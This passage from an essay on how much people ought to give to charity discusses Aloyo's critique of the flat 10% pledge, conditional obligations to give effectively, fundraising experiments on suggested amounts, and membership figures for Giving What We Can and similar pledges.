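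Defenders of the principle could reply that the stakes are high enough to justify it. This may be true, but they would be giving up the claim that the principle is easy to meet. They could instead count the secretary among the people with unusually high costs or, as a reviewer of Aloyo's article suggested, compare people's incomes with those of their neighbours. Either change would protect him, though paying rent in New York and having a baby are not unusual.

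Aloyo also thinks the exception is too vague to guide people. "Most" of the top half could mean anything from just over a quarter of the population to nearly half. People tend to believe that those richer than themselves can give more easily, so a donor who wants to be an exception will probably find a reason. The former donors in Give.org's survey, for example, thought that wealthier people should give instead of them.

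Aloyo next objects to the figure of 0.1, which comes from comparing different people, one of whom earns 10% less than the other. But a donor goes from having the money to not having it, and psychologists have found that people mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it. Someone who gives reluctantly might therefore feel worse than a neighbour who never had the money. Aloyo knows of no study that measures how giving away a tenth of their income affects the happiness of ordinary people, rather than people who already wanted to give it. He accepts that the effect would probably be small next to the good the money does. It might also fade, and donors who start giving when they get a pay rise could avoid much of it.

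Happiness is an awkward measure of sacrifice in any case. Aloyo borrows an example from the philosophers Christian Barry and Holly Lawford-Smith, in which a miser is distraught at giving away a small sum, while a doctor fulfils her dream by treating the poor in harsh conditions. If only feelings counted, the miser would have made the greater sacrifice. Barry and Lawford-Smith prefer to ask how a loss would affect a reasonable person. Giving a tenth is also a much greater sacrifice for the secretary than for the surgeon on that test.

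This makes the flat rate look unfair. The surgeon, who takes home $300,000, could give a tenth and hardly notice, whereas the secretary would have to rearrange his life. Peter Murphy (2014), in *So How Much Should I Give?*, a guide to teaching Singer's work, expects students discussing a tithe to raise the same problem and to notice that a tithe ignores wealth.

Aloyo's example of that problem is a woman with $100 billion in property and a bank account that pays no interest. She has no income, so pledging a tenth of it would not require her to give anything. Few real billionaires are in this position, but the difference between income and wealth affects ordinary people too. White Americans have about six times as much wealth as Black Americans on average, largely because of past and present racism. Two people with the same salary can therefore have very different savings to fall back on if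 they lose their jobs. Giving What We Can partly addressed this later in 2023, when it let members include a share of their wealth in the pledge. At the suggested 2.5%, the woman with $100 billion would give $2.5 billion a year.

### Aloyo's progressive alternative

Under Aloyo's progressive principle, everyone should give at least the share of their resources that they could give up with little change to their quality of life. Richer people owe a larger share because they can more easily spare it. Each person's share also depends on their wealth, debts, childcare and other costs, and people with little money could contribute time or goods instead.

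He doesn't propose official rates, but he works through an example for the surgeon. She gives nothing on the first $50,000 of her after-tax income, 10% on the next $25,000, 20% on the next $75,000 and a third on the rest. Applied to other incomes, the same rates look like this:

| After-tax income | Flat tenth | Aloyo's example rates |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
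| $100,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| $125,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $67,500 |

The surgeon would still have more than $19,000 a month. She would give more than three times what Singer's 2019 scale suggests for the same income, while anyone with an income below $125,000 would give less than a tenth of it. The rates are only a starting point, since a donor's other circumstances matter. Aloyo thinks the secretary might reasonably give nothing while he has a baby and student debt, and one or a few per cent if he had no debt and lived with a partner. Aloyo also thinks billionaires should give away most of what they own.

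MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord have good replies to Aloyo. Their principle sets a minimum, so it doesn't stop anyone from asking the surgeon for 22%. A tenth is also easy to remember and check, whereas Aloyo's principle needs a calculator with entries for housing, health care, childcare, debt and savings. Aloyo objects that the word "most" lets people excuse themselves, but "easy" allows even more excuses. A surgeon with a large mortgage and three children at private school may sincerely believe she has nothing to spare.

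Aloyo accepts that a simple tithe might do more good in practice, and that nobody has the evidence to settle the question. Until someone does, he prefers the progressive principle, partly because the rich hold so much of the money. A billionaire who gives $1 billion contributes as much as 250,000 secretaries who each give a tenth of $40,000. His view is a more convincing account of what people owe than a flat rate is. It is hard to believe that the secretary and the surgeon have the same duty because a single rate is easier to remember, although that could be a good reason to use one in a pledge.

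### Free to give, but not to waste it

Some philosophers try to avoid the question of how much people owe. On their view, giving may be optional, but people who do give must give where the money will do the most good. Pummer illustrated this kind of conditional obligation with a case of two runaway trolleys, in which anyone willing to lose an arm to save strangers must save the hundred and not the one.

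Joe Horton (a different philosopher from Keith Horton) found a puzzle in such cases, which he calls the all or nothing problem. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both, but either way the building will crush your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. It seems wrong to save only one child, because you could save both without further injury. But then someone who isn't willing to save both apparently ought to save neither, since doing nothing is permissible and saving one isn't. That can't be right, because one more child would die just so that this person could avoid acting wrongly.

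Horton's solution is that your willingness to make the sacrifice changes what you may do. If you would give up your arms to save one child, you can't use the loss of your arms as an excuse for not saving both. You must save both, and doing nothing is no longer acceptable. Likewise, someone who plans to give $5,500 to an ineffective charity can't escape criticism by keeping the money, because they are willing to part with it.

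This would suit effective altruists well, because they could criticise wasteful giving without telling anybody how much to give, and people who think Singer asks too much could still join them. But Brian Berkey, whose objection Berg borrows, argues in *Effectiveness and Demandingness* (2020) that this position isn't enough for them, because conditional obligations cover far fewer donations than the trolley cases suggest.

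In the trolley and building cases, choosing the better option requires no extra sacrifice, but in charitable giving it usually does. Suppose a woman wants to give $5,500 to the hospice that cared for her father. The same money would save a child's life if spent on mosquito nets. Switching would cost her no extra money, but she would lose the chance to support something she loves, which might matter more to her than a $5,500 holiday. If it is morally permissible for her to take the holiday while a child dies, it is hard to see how it could be wrong for her to help the hospice.

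If a child's life outweighs the donor's attachment to the hospice, it also outweighs the holiday, and then her duty to give is no longer conditional. Conditional obligations still apply to donors who don't much mind which charity they support, such as someone who sponsors a colleague's marathon. But many people give because they care about a particular cause, and these are the donors effective altruists most want to persuade.

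Berkey concludes that effective altruists must defend an unconditional duty to give if they want to keep their criticism of ineffective giving. The very weak principle of sacrifice would provide one. It would require the woman to use a tenth of her income where it does the most good, but she could then support the hospice with some of the rest. Berg says the movement's 10% benchmark leaves its members similarly free. Pummer's rule makes no such allowance, because it applies to every dollar she gives away, including those beyond the first tenth.

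## Does asking for more raise more, or put people off?

Singer wants to advocate whatever level of giving raises the largest total. Whether asking for 10% would raise more than asking for 5% depends on how many people the higher request would put off. A simple model, with invented numbers of followers, illustrates roughly how many people it could put off and still raise more.

Suppose an organisation asks people to give a share *p* of their income. They already give a share *b*, their baseline giving. A fraction *a(p)* of them agree and then give exactly what the standard asks. The extra money per person asked, as a share of income, is:

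(*p* − *b*) × *a(p)*

If people give nothing now, each follower of a 10% standard adds twice as much as each follower of a 5% standard, so asking for 10% raises more if it attracts more than half as many followers. If people already give 2%, each follower adds three percentage points under a 5% standard and eight under a 10% standard, so asking for 10% raises more if it attracts more than three-eighths as many followers. Asking these people for 1% would add nothing, which is MacAskill's complaint about that request.

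The right baseline depends on what one wants to increase. *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola, 2024) notes that annual donations in the United States come to about 2% of GDP, so 2% is a sensible baseline for charity as a whole. Very little of that money goes to fighting malaria or extreme poverty, so for a charity that works on either, nearly everything a new follower gives is extra, and the break-even share is close to half.

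Take 1,000 people who each earn $60,000 and give $1,200 (2%). Suppose 100 of them would agree to a flat 5%, and 40 would agree to 10%.

| | 5% standard | 10% standard |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 100 | 40 |
| Extra gift per follower per year | $1,800 | $4,800 |
| Extra money per year | $180,000 | $192,000 |
| Average time people keep it up | 20 years | 10 years |
| Extra money in total | $3.6 million | $1.92 million |

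The 10% standard raises slightly more each year, because its 40 followers are just above the 37.5 needed to break even. But if they keep giving for ten years on average, and followers of the 5% standard for twenty, the 5% standard raises nearly twice as much in total. The 10% standard would then need 75 followers to match that total. Real pledgers do drop out, so how long they keep giving matters as much as how many join.

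A lower standard also loses money from people who would have given more. The 40 people who would agree to 10% are presumably among the 100 who would agree to 5%. If the organisation asks only for 5%, each of those 40 gives $3,000 a year less than they were willing to, which loses $120,000. The other 60 add $108,000, which doesn't quite make up for the loss.

In this example, an organisation that could ask each person for the most they would accept would raise $300,000 a year. It can't do that, but it can offer both options, much as Giving What We Can offers a Trial Pledge beside its 10% Pledge. Some of the 40 would then choose the easier option, but offering both would still raise more than offering only 10% if no more than 36 did so and the other 60 weren't put off by seeing the larger figure.

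The model leaves out people who refuse a request for 10% but start giving, say, 4%. Fundraising experiments suggest that this response is quite common.

### Hearing about a larger gift

Singer's evidence that higher requests work, up to a point, came from research on American public radio. In *A Field Experiment in Charitable Contribution*, Shang and Croson (2009) had experimenters answer the phones during a station's fund drives in June and September 2003. Before asking how much a caller wanted to pledge, the experimenters told some callers about a real gift of $75, $180 or $300 from another member, and mentioned no gift to the rest. A sticky note hid the line about the other member's gift until the caller had answered the first question, so the experimenters couldn't be friendlier to some groups from the start.

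Of the 571 people who called, 538 gave complete enough information for the main analysis. Callers who heard about the $300 gift pledged $119.70 on average, 12% more than the $106.72 average for callers who heard about no gift. Mentioning $75, the previous year's median gift, made no clear difference. The effect of mentioning $180 was statistically significant in only some tests.

Of the 137 callers who heard about the $300 gift, only one gave exactly $300 and seven gave more. The main change was among smaller gifts, where the share of callers giving $75 fell from 12% to 5% and the share giving $120 rose from 32% to 41%. Most callers who heard the high figure seem to have treated it as a reason to give a bit more.

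The effect was clear only among new members, who probably had less idea of what a normal gift was. They didn't seem to feel cheated afterward. A year later, 32% of the new members who had heard about the $300 gift donated again, compared with 12% of those who had heard nothing. Including people who didn't donate again, the station received about $30 per person from the first group and $11 from the second.

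This is good evidence that a high example can increase the size of gifts. It doesn't show whether high examples put people off, because everyone in the experiment had already called to donate. It also doesn't show where a higher figure stops helping, since $300 was the largest amount Shang and Croson tried. They stayed below $360 because the station invited donors at that level to social events, and they didn't want prestige to confuse the results. The $300 example was nearly three times what callers gave without a prompt. There is no reason to expect the same multiple to apply to the share of income people give, although three times the usual 2% would be 6%, close to Singer's figure.

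Later evidence is mixed. A replication among mostly renewing members found no effect, which fits Shang and Croson's result for that group. But in another radio campaign, renewing members gave more after hearing about a gift larger than their own last one, and less after hearing about a smaller one. Advertising 5% could likewise lead someone who would have given 8% to give less.

Experiments that include people who haven't yet decided to donate show more clearly that asking for more can put people off. *The Effect of Social Information on Giving from Lapsed Donors* analyses letters that a large charity sent to former supporters. Mentioning another donor's relatively high gift raised the average donation by $14.95, or 45%, but lowered the probability of donating by 4.1%.

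The drop can be much bigger. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *News About Small Gifts From Others Can Prod People to Give* describes an experiment in which students played a game for money and could then give some of their winnings to charity. Those who first heard about a 50-cent gift were 61% more likely to donate, while those who heard about a $5 gift were 40% less likely to. The students were giving from small sums they had just won, so we can't infer much from the percentages about giving from a salary. But the experiment does show that a generous example can discourage people from giving at all.

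Telling people how many others give, rather than how much, might also help. Shang and Croson describe an experiment by the economists Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier, who wrote to university students about two charitable funds. Of the students told that 64% of students had contributed, 77% gave, compared with 74.7% of those given a figure of 46%, which was based on a longer period. The difference was statistically significant only after Frey and Meier allowed for each student's past giving. A standard may therefore attract a few more followers because it already has many, but this experiment gives no reason to expect a large effect.

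### Suggested amounts

A suggested donation is closer to a giving standard than news of somebody else's gift, because it tells people what the charity would like from them. In 2011 the Bavarian State Opera wrote to 19,500 people who had bought tickets in the past year, asking for money to introduce disadvantaged children to classical music. The economists Maja Adena, Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul randomly varied the letters. Some suggested €100, some suggested €200, and some named no amount. J-PAL's *The Use of Nonbinding Contribution Suggestions for a Charitable Fundraising Scheme* reports the response rates and average gifts, from which one can work out the money raised per letter:

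| Suggestion | Share who gave | Average gift | Raised per 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | €71.40 | About €2,210 |
| €100 | 2.8% | €88.17 | About €2,470 |
| €200 | 2.3% | €102.40 | About €2,360 |

The differences in the last column are too small to distinguish from chance. Larger suggestions brought in larger gifts from fewer people, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Doubling the suggestion from €100 to €200 kept 82% of the donors but raised the average gift by only 16%, so it brought in less money. To raise as much, the higher suggestion needed to keep about 86% of donors, rather than the half that would be enough in the simple model. Only 22% of those who gave after reading the €200 letter gave €200, while 54% of those who gave after reading the €100 letter gave €100. When people are free to give less than the charity asks, asking for more adds much less to each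 gift than the simple model assumes.

Adena's *How Is Charitable Giving Influenced by Suggestions of a Contribution-Level?* reports that people who had received a suggestion still gave that amount more often after the experiment, when the letters no longer suggested an amount.

Online donation forms allow much larger experiments. *Defaults and Donations* (Altmann, Falk and colleagues, 2014) studied nearly 684,000 visits to donation pages on Betterplace, a German fundraising website, over eleven months. The donation amount was pre-filled as €10, €20, €50 or zero, and visitors could change it to any amount. The three positive amounts matched the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of earlier donations.

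Each default became the most common gift among the people who saw it, but none made a statistically significant difference to the average donation per visit. Including the vast majority of people who gave nothing, that average was €1.69 with no default and €1.70, €1.68 and €1.77 with the €10, €20 and €50 defaults.

How the defaults changed the size of gifts is relevant to the worry that people will settle for 5%. The €10 default raised the share of donors who gave exactly €10 by 6.4 percentage points. About two-thirds of that increase replaced larger gifts, and a third replaced smaller ones. The €50 default mostly replaced smaller gifts, but slightly fewer visitors donated (3.23% instead of 3.35%), which offset the gain. The drop in donors was only weakly significant, though the results of the opera letters would lead us to expect it.

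The same experiment contains one of the closest parallels to a percentage standard. The form also asked donors to add something for Betterplace itself, with a default of 5%, 10% or 15% of their main donation. Slightly more than half of donors accepted 5%, about 40% accepted 10%, and about 30% accepted 15%. About three-quarters as many donors accepted the 10% default as accepted the 5% default, and half as many would have been enough to raise the same amount from them. The 15% default brought in roughly 80% more for Betterplace than the 5% default, without reducing donations to the charities.

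This doesn't prove that a 10% pledge would raise more than a 5% one. On a typical €20 donation, donors were choosing between adding €1, €2 or €3, and many may barely have looked at the box. Altmann and colleagues suspect that even higher defaults would eventually have put people off.

Urminsky and Goswami (2016), in *When Should the Ask be a Nudge?*, found a similar trade-off in eight studies with 11,508 participants. A low default persuaded more people to donate but reduced the average gift. Defaults increased revenue in their field experiment, though they warn that the two effects can cancel out. Fundraisers seem to worry mostly about asking for too much. Goswami told Biddle (2016), in *Study examines how organizations can boost charitable giving*, that about three-quarters of charities suggest no amount in their online appeals, and that the rest tend to suggest low amounts, often because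 they fear a backlash.

The evidence is a little more favourable to high suggestions than these two German experiments imply. *Checking Out Charity* (2021) reviews earlier work, including experiments by James Edwards and John List as well as the opera letters. It calls the results mixed but concludes that, on the whole, larger suggestions reduce the number of donors and increase the average gift and the total.

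A large recent experiment had similar results. Researchers at Stanford's Golub Capital Social Impact Lab worked with PayPal for 14 months to test the donation buttons on its charity website with more than 400,000 users. The standard buttons were for $25, $50, $75 and $100. The researchers replaced the unpopular $75 button with a $10 button for some users and a $200 button for others. The $10 button attracted more donors, and the $200 button raised more money.

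*New Research Could Help Nonprofits Attract Millions of Online Donors* (Savchuk, 2024) reports that both changes also made people more likely to donate through PayPal again, and that they gave more in total for up to 18 months. So the large option, at least, did not increase first gifts by reducing later ones. Susan Athey, the economist who directs the lab, thinks people also take such buttons as a sign of what is acceptable to give. A low one attracts new donors but leads some existing donors to reduce their gifts to that amount.

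The researchers reduced the trade-off by showing different buttons to different people. An organisation could similarly ask people on lower incomes for less. This supports both a scale that rises with income, like Singer's, and offering more than one pledge. An organisation that promotes one public standard still has to choose a single right amount to give, while a website with four buttons can suggest several.

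### Starting very low, or starting very high

In a 1976 paper, the psychologists Robert Cialdini and David Schroeder studied what happens when a charity collector adds that even a penny will help. This makes it awkward for people to say they can't afford to give, but the collector isn't asking them to give only a penny. If more people give and their gifts are no smaller, the charity raises more money at no extra cost.

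Two reviews both find that the phrase gets more people to give. *The Legitimization of Paltry Contributions as a Compliance-Gaining Technique* (2017) combines 34 comparisons with 3,181 people and finds a correlation of 0.22 between using the phrase and getting a donation, roughly the difference between 39% and 61% of people agreeing. But donors gave less on average, and the totals were about the same. *A meta-analytic review of the legitimization of paltry favors compliance strategy* (2016) reports higher totals and no marked fall in gift size.

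The disagreement over totals is hard to resolve because there is less evidence on totals than on how many people agree. The finding that totals are similar was based on 18 comparisons from American samples, with 2,054 people in all, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *What works to promote charitable donations*.

Reeves, Macolini and Martin found in *Legitimizing Paltry Contributions* that the phrase worked when collectors asked for money on the spot, but virtually nobody gave when asked to post a donation later. Perhaps people give a little to avoid looking mean in front of the collector, and lose that motive once the collector has gone. Someone who promises 1% of their income at a university stall, then has to fill in an online banking form at home, is in much the same position.

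Making a small request first can also get more people to agree to a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique. The textbook chapter *Compliance* says that the technique often doubles or triples the share of people who agree to the second request, and cites a 1966 study by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser. The usual explanation is that people who have freely helped once start to see themselves as helpful.

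NonProfit PRO's *How Asking for Less Will Get You More* describes a Canadian Cancer Society campaign in the suburbs of Toronto. When the society asked people directly for a donation, 46% gave. When collectors first asked people to wear a lapel pin promoting the campaign, everyone agreed, and a day later more than 90% donated.

This evidence supports Jessica La Mesa's claim that a small, achievable goal makes a larger one feel possible, but only up to a point. Wearing a pin and giving to a collector the next day are both easy, whereas going from 1% to 10% of a $60,000 income means giving another $5,400 a year. PayPal has also tested a small first gift of money, by asking shoppers for $1 at the checkout. The main worry had been that this would reduce later giving, but Savchuk reports that it had no significant effect, positive or negative, on whether shoppers later donated through PayPal, how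 often they did, or how much they gave.

Singer's book does the reverse, first arguing for giving away most of what one has and then proposing about 5%. A salesman uses the same technique, called door-in-the-face, when he names a high price and then drops it. The second request looks like a concession, and people may feel they ought to make one in return. According to Commons Library's *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations*, people say they are more likely to donate when asked this way, but they don't donate more.

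Singer means his first request seriously, and a reader who spends several hours with his argument has more to base a decision on than someone asked at the door. But if his readers respond as people in these studies do, many will agree that 5% is very reasonable but not give it.

### Sachs's case for demanding more

In *Demanding the demanding* (2019), Ben Sachs reviews the evidence on whether strict demands backfire and concludes that nobody should be at all confident that they do. He tentatively proposes that people who accept a demanding moral theory will come close to living up to it.

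He calls this the "fudge factor" theory. Its main support is an experiment by the psychologist Nina Mazar and colleagues, who gave people a test with small cash bonuses and a chance to cheat. As Berg describes the results, people consistently cheated, but only by a little. Mazar argues that people cheat as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Sachs infers that people who accept a strict duty to give will behave similarly, giving somewhat less than they think they should but not drastically less.

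If he is right, a strict demand could put off nearly everyone who hears it and still raise more money than a 5% standard. Someone who earns $60,000 and thinks they ought to give half, but manages only four-fifths of that, gives $24,000. That is $22,800 more than the $1,200 they gave before. Eight such people would add more than the 100 followers of a 5% standard in the earlier example.

Berg replies that the experiment could also support the opposite conclusion. The people in it were willing to cheat for gains of about ten cents, on a single occasion. If they fudge when so little is at stake, they might fudge far more, or refuse altogether, when a standard asks for a large part of their income every year for life. Sachs admits that this is possible and that there isn't much evidence that his theory applies to giving.

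Berg's reply is persuasive, and the inference from cheating has a further problem. What people need to do to keep thinking well of themselves depends on the people around them. A student who copies every answer knows that this is cheating, whatever other students do. But someone who accepts Singer's argument and gives 10%, far less than it demands, can easily feel generous because most people they know give 2%.

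Effective altruists seem to be an example. Many are utilitarians, yet the movement's usual benchmark is only 10% of income, and even Singer admits he falls short of his own strict standard.

That is evidence against Sachs's theory, but less clearly against making strict demands. Someone who believes they should give away half but gives only 20% still gives four times the 5% standard. The strict belief may not be why they give more, since unusually generous people may also be unusually willing to accept a demanding argument.

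Sachs's theory also doesn't address how many people would accept a strict demand, because it covers only those who do. People who worry about strict demands mostly worry about those who hear the argument, decide that morality can't require so much, and carry on as before. If fewer than eight of the 100 potential 5% givers accepted the strict standard, it would raise less than the moderate one, even if those who accepted it gave only a fifth less than it required.

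### From one donation to a share of income

Most of these experiments involved a single gift of less than €200, while a 10% pledge might cost $6,000 a year for forty years. That difference is too large for us to use the results to pick the best percentage to ask for, but they are some evidence of how people respond to a suggested number.

The most consistent finding is that higher requests bring in fewer but larger gifts. A demanding request seems unlikely to drive nearly everyone away, since doubling the suggested amount at the opera lost fewer than one donor in five. Most people who respond to a high request seem to treat it as a guide and choose their own amount, rather than simply give what was asked.

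The difference matters because a public standard can influence people who don't meet it. Someone who reads that 10% is a good amount to give, and decides on 4%, has still been moved by the standard. But someone who wants to give 4% can't honestly sign the 10% Pledge, so they have to sign something else or nothing. The experiments on suggested amounts are therefore a better guide to what happens when Singer publishes a number in a book than when Giving What We Can asks for a signature. The simple model is closer to the truth for a pledge, but nobody knows *a(p)*.

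The comparison is harder still because an annual standard gives people a chance to donate every year, and the Commons Library summary reports that donors gave less when they knew they would have several chances. But new radio members and PayPal users who saw larger figures were more likely to give again. Neither group had promised anything, though, and giving another $100 is much easier than finding another $6,000.

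Asking can also keep people away, and an experiment that counts only the people it reaches can miss this. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman found that asking people for money strongly increases giving but also makes people avoid the person asking. They think people do this because they know they will feel sympathy and give if asked, so avoidance needn't mean that they resent the request. A movement known for asking for a tenth, or a half, might lose people who never come to a talk or open the book, and its figures wouldn't count them as refusals.

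What a charity asks for may matter less than either side supposes. *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* pools 21 systematic reviews of ways to increase giving, covering 1,339 studies and more than two million people. The average effect is a correlation of 0.08, roughly the difference between 46% and 54% of people donating. Many of the reviews had weaknesses, so the true figure could well be different. Changing a number on a form costs little, so even a small effect is worth having. But getting people to give 10% of their income instead of 2% would be a much larger change than fundraisers usually achieve.

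An organisation could easily start a direct test by showing a random half of its website visitors a 5% pledge and the other half a 10% pledge, then recording what everyone gives. With 20,000 visitors in each group, and one in a hundred signing the 5% pledge, that pledge would get 200 signatures. The 10% pledge would then break even at 100 signatures, so 150 would be far above that number and 50 far below it. The organisation could count the signatures within months, but it would need many years to find out which group gave more.

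## How many people follow these standards?

No one has directly tested how many people each standard attracts, so the best evidence is how many have signed up to it. Singer's pledge and the 10% Pledge both date from 2009, and other organisations have since tried asking for less. Membership figures show how many people are willing to promise to give, but not how many do. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that the organisation can see the donations of only about 30% of its pledgers.

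### From 23 members to 11,476

Giving What We Can grew from 23 members at its launch to 264 by 2012. Michael Kremer, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize, was one of the first to join. Giving What We Can's *Highlights from 2015* reports 1,118 members in June 2015, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Membership reached about 5,000 in 2020 and 10,000 in August 2025.

These counts leave out people who made smaller or shorter promises. Giving What We Can's *5000 members* lists about 500 people with other commitments separately, and the milestone in its *August News* (2025) covers only the 10% Pledge. The early figures fit the organisation's database, in which 270 of the 10% Pledges had start dates before the end of 2012.

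The latest count of 10% Pledges, from November 2026, is 11,476. Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* includes Further Pledges in that number, but they barely affect it, because *The 🔸10% Pledge* showed only 22 of them in August. (An older version of the website showed 50, along with 10,309 10% Pledges and 1,226 Trial Pledges.) Another 1,819 people have an active Trial Pledge, for a total of 13,295.

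That is still a tiny group. Singer's calculation for the 2019 scale covered 77.5 million American tax returns. If every 10% pledger in the world had filed one of those returns, pledgers would account for about one in 6,750 of them.

### The slowdown of 2023

Membership totals hide how uneven the growth has been. Giving What We Can has published the number of pledges in its database by the year they began:

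| Year | New 10% Pledges | New Trial Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 399 | 125 |
| 2015 | 687 | 292 |
| 2016 | 979 | 506 |
| 2017 | 920 | 377 |
| 2018 | 618 | 383 |
| 2019 | 533 | 335 |
| 2020 | 1,043 | 783 |
| 2021 | 1,231 | 998 |
| 2022 | 1,520 | 978 |
| 2023 | 584 | 481 |
| 2024 | 790 | 781 |

New 10% Pledges fell by 62% in 2023. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, attributes the drop to slower growth in effective altruism as a whole and to Giving What We Can not concentrating on recruiting pledgers until early 2024.

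The first reason has a lot to do with FTX. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, just before the weeks when people are most likely to pledge, and the board of Giving What We Can's parent charity told the organisation to pause its seasonal campaigns. Afterwards, many members who used to recommend the pledge became less willing to do so in public. Falling technology and cryptocurrency prices had already made some large donors poorer. The year 2022 had also been unusually good for pledges, partly because of the publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, so some decline was likely anyway.

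The number of new 10% Pledges had also fallen earlier, by almost half between 2016 and 2019, when few people had heard of FTX.

The size of the request probably doesn't explain the drop in 2023. If people had suddenly found 10% too much to promise, they would likely have switched to the Trial Pledge, but new Trial Pledges fell by half that year.

The number of new pledges has partly recovered. Giving What We Can signed up 1,080 new 10% pledgers in 2025, according to Klijnstra (2026), who works there. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that this was 24% more than in 2024, and that new Trial Pledges rose by 43%. About 30% of the new pledges in 2025 came through partner organisations and from booths at effective altruism conferences. The booths mostly reach people who already know the argument for pledging.

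### A million pledgers

Giving What We Can's long-term goal is one million pledgers who together give $3 billion a year to high-impact charities. That is an average of $3,000 each, or a tenth of a $30,000 income, so the goal doesn't depend on recruiting rich people. The organisation would need to recruit about 87 times as many people as have pledged so far, which it hopes to do by 2040.

Its target for 2026 was roughly 1,500 new 10% Pledges, about as many as in its best year. It looks likely to fall short. The number of pledgers rose by 902, from 10,574 in January to 11,476 in mid-November. Around 50 people a year end their pledges, so there were perhaps 950 new ones. Reaching the target would take about 550 more in the last few weeks of the year. December is a good month for pledges, but *Welcome to our 978 new giving pledges* (2021) reported a record December with 261.

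The longer-term targets are even harder to reach. Even if Giving What We Can got 1,500 new pledges in 2026, increased that number by 40% every year, and never lost a member, it would have about 17,000 pledgers at the end of 2028, short of the more than 20,000 it hopes for. At the end of 2040, it would have about 590,000. Klijnstra writes that the organisation is aiming for larger numbers in later years. If total membership instead kept growing at about 10% a year, close to its pace in 2026, there would be about 44,000 pledgers in 2040.

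Nothing in the first 17 years suggests that a 10% standard will soon become a norm for ordinary people. But a goal can be useful even if nobody expects to meet it, and 44,000 people giving a tenth of their incomes would still do a great deal of good.

### Have easier standards attracted more people?

On the whole, the organisations that ask for less aren't much bigger than those that ask for more. They ought to be if asking for less brings in many more people.

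| Standard | What it asks | Main audience | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% Pledge | 10% of income until retirement | Young professionals and students | 11,476 |
| Trial Pledge | 1% or more of income, for six months to five years | The same | 1,819 active, 5,694 completed |
| The Life You Can Save's pledge | The Giving Scale, from 1% | Singer's readers | More than 1,700 in the first three weeks or so |
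| One for the World's 1% Pledge | 1% of current or future income | University students | About 700 donating |
| Founders Pledge | At least 2% of the proceeds from selling a business | Entrepreneurs | More than 2,200 |

Singer's pledge is the best evidence for the easier standard. It attracted 1,700 people in its first three weeks, while the 10% Pledge, which started later the same year, took until 2016 to attract as many. But Singer was already famous and had a new book to promote his pledge. The early signatures also don't show how many people would have joined in an ordinary month, or how many of the 1,700 went on to give.

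One for the World is a charity that recruits mainly through university chapters. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* presents its 1% Pledge as an easy, low-cost way to start giving. An undated profile, *One For the World (OftW)*, lists about 700 active donors, 1,650 people who have pledged but not yet started giving, and 2,000 who have lapsed. Of the roughly 2,700 people who had ever started giving, about three-quarters had stopped.

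The charity's own guide for chapter leaders is more encouraging. One for the World's *Pledge Retention* reports that 78% of the money undergraduate chapters pledge for a given year arrives, as does 86% of the money from business school chapters. Both accounts can be right, because if a fifth of donors stopped each year, only about a third would be left after five years.

A 1% pledge can also be harder to sign than it sounds. One for the World asks students for a payment card when they pledge, even if their first donation is years away. Fredericks, writing for the organisation, reports that this put off students at Middlebury, an American college. Whitfield points out that Giving What We Can has never required pledgers to record their donations. For a student with no salary, entering a card number may well be a bigger obstacle than promising 10% of a future income. By Fredericks's count, One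 for the World, with 35 campus chapters, had moved $3.4 million to charities.

How much a pledge raises depends greatly on who takes it, as Founders Pledge shows. Its members are entrepreneurs who promise to donate a share of what they make when they sell their companies. The minimum is 2%, and the average promise was about 7% in 2018. Founders Pledge's *5 Moments of Progress We’re Proud Of* reports more than 2,200 members who have donated over $2 billion. Giving What We Can has five times as many 10% pledgers as Founders Pledge has members, but its members have given only $396 million through their pledges, about a fifth as much.

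The $2 billion given by Founders Pledge members doesn't show that asking for 2% works better than asking for 10%. A founder who sells a company for $50 million and gives 2% of the proceeds donates $1 million. Someone earning $60,000 a year and giving 10% would need more than 160 years to donate as much. Founders Pledge also advises members according to their own values, so some of the money went to causes that Giving What We Can wouldn't recommend. Founders Pledge spends more per member, too. Its budget was $8.2 million in 2023, while Giving What We Can cost its funders $2.3 million in 2025.

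The fairest comparison is between the 10% Pledge and the Trial Pledge, because the same organisation offers both on the same website. From 2014 to 2024, the 10% Pledge had 9,304 starts and the Trial Pledge had 6,039. The 10% Pledge, the stricter of the two, was more popular in every one of those years. However, visitors to the website of an organisation known for a 10% pledge are not typical of the public, and the organisation presents the Trial Pledge as a second choice for those "not ready for 10%". An organisation that put 1% at the top of the page might get quite different numbers.

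The Trial Pledge, which is easier to keep, has also been catching up with the 10% Pledge. In 2016 there were nearly two 10% Pledges for every Trial Pledge, and in 2024 the numbers were almost equal. Between August and mid-November 2026, the number of active Trial Pledges rose 13%, from 1,603 to 1,819, while the number of 10% pledgers rose 3%.

Some people use the Trial Pledge as a first step. Of 4,892 Trial Pledges that began between 2014 and 2023 and ended by 2024, about 10% led to a 10% Pledge. This modestly supports La Mesa's view that meeting a small goal makes a larger one feel possible, though some of these people would presumably have taken the larger pledge anyway.

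The record offers little evidence that lower standards automatically attract many people. Who is asked, and by whom, seems to matter more than the percentage.

### What effective altruists give

Most people who identify with effective altruism give less than 10% of their income. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has surveyed them about their donations several times. In its *EA Survey 2019*, the median respondent had given 3.23% in 2018, and 20% had given 10% or more.

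Even among respondents who worked full time, weren't students and earned more than $10,000, the median was only 3.38%, and 24% gave at least 10%. Of the $16.1 million donated in total, 57% came from 1.3% of donors.

A few people give so much that they raise the averages. *EA Survey 2017 Series* reports a mean of 7.98% for 2016 but a median of 4.28%. It also warns that people who gave little may have been less likely to answer, in which case the true figures are lower.

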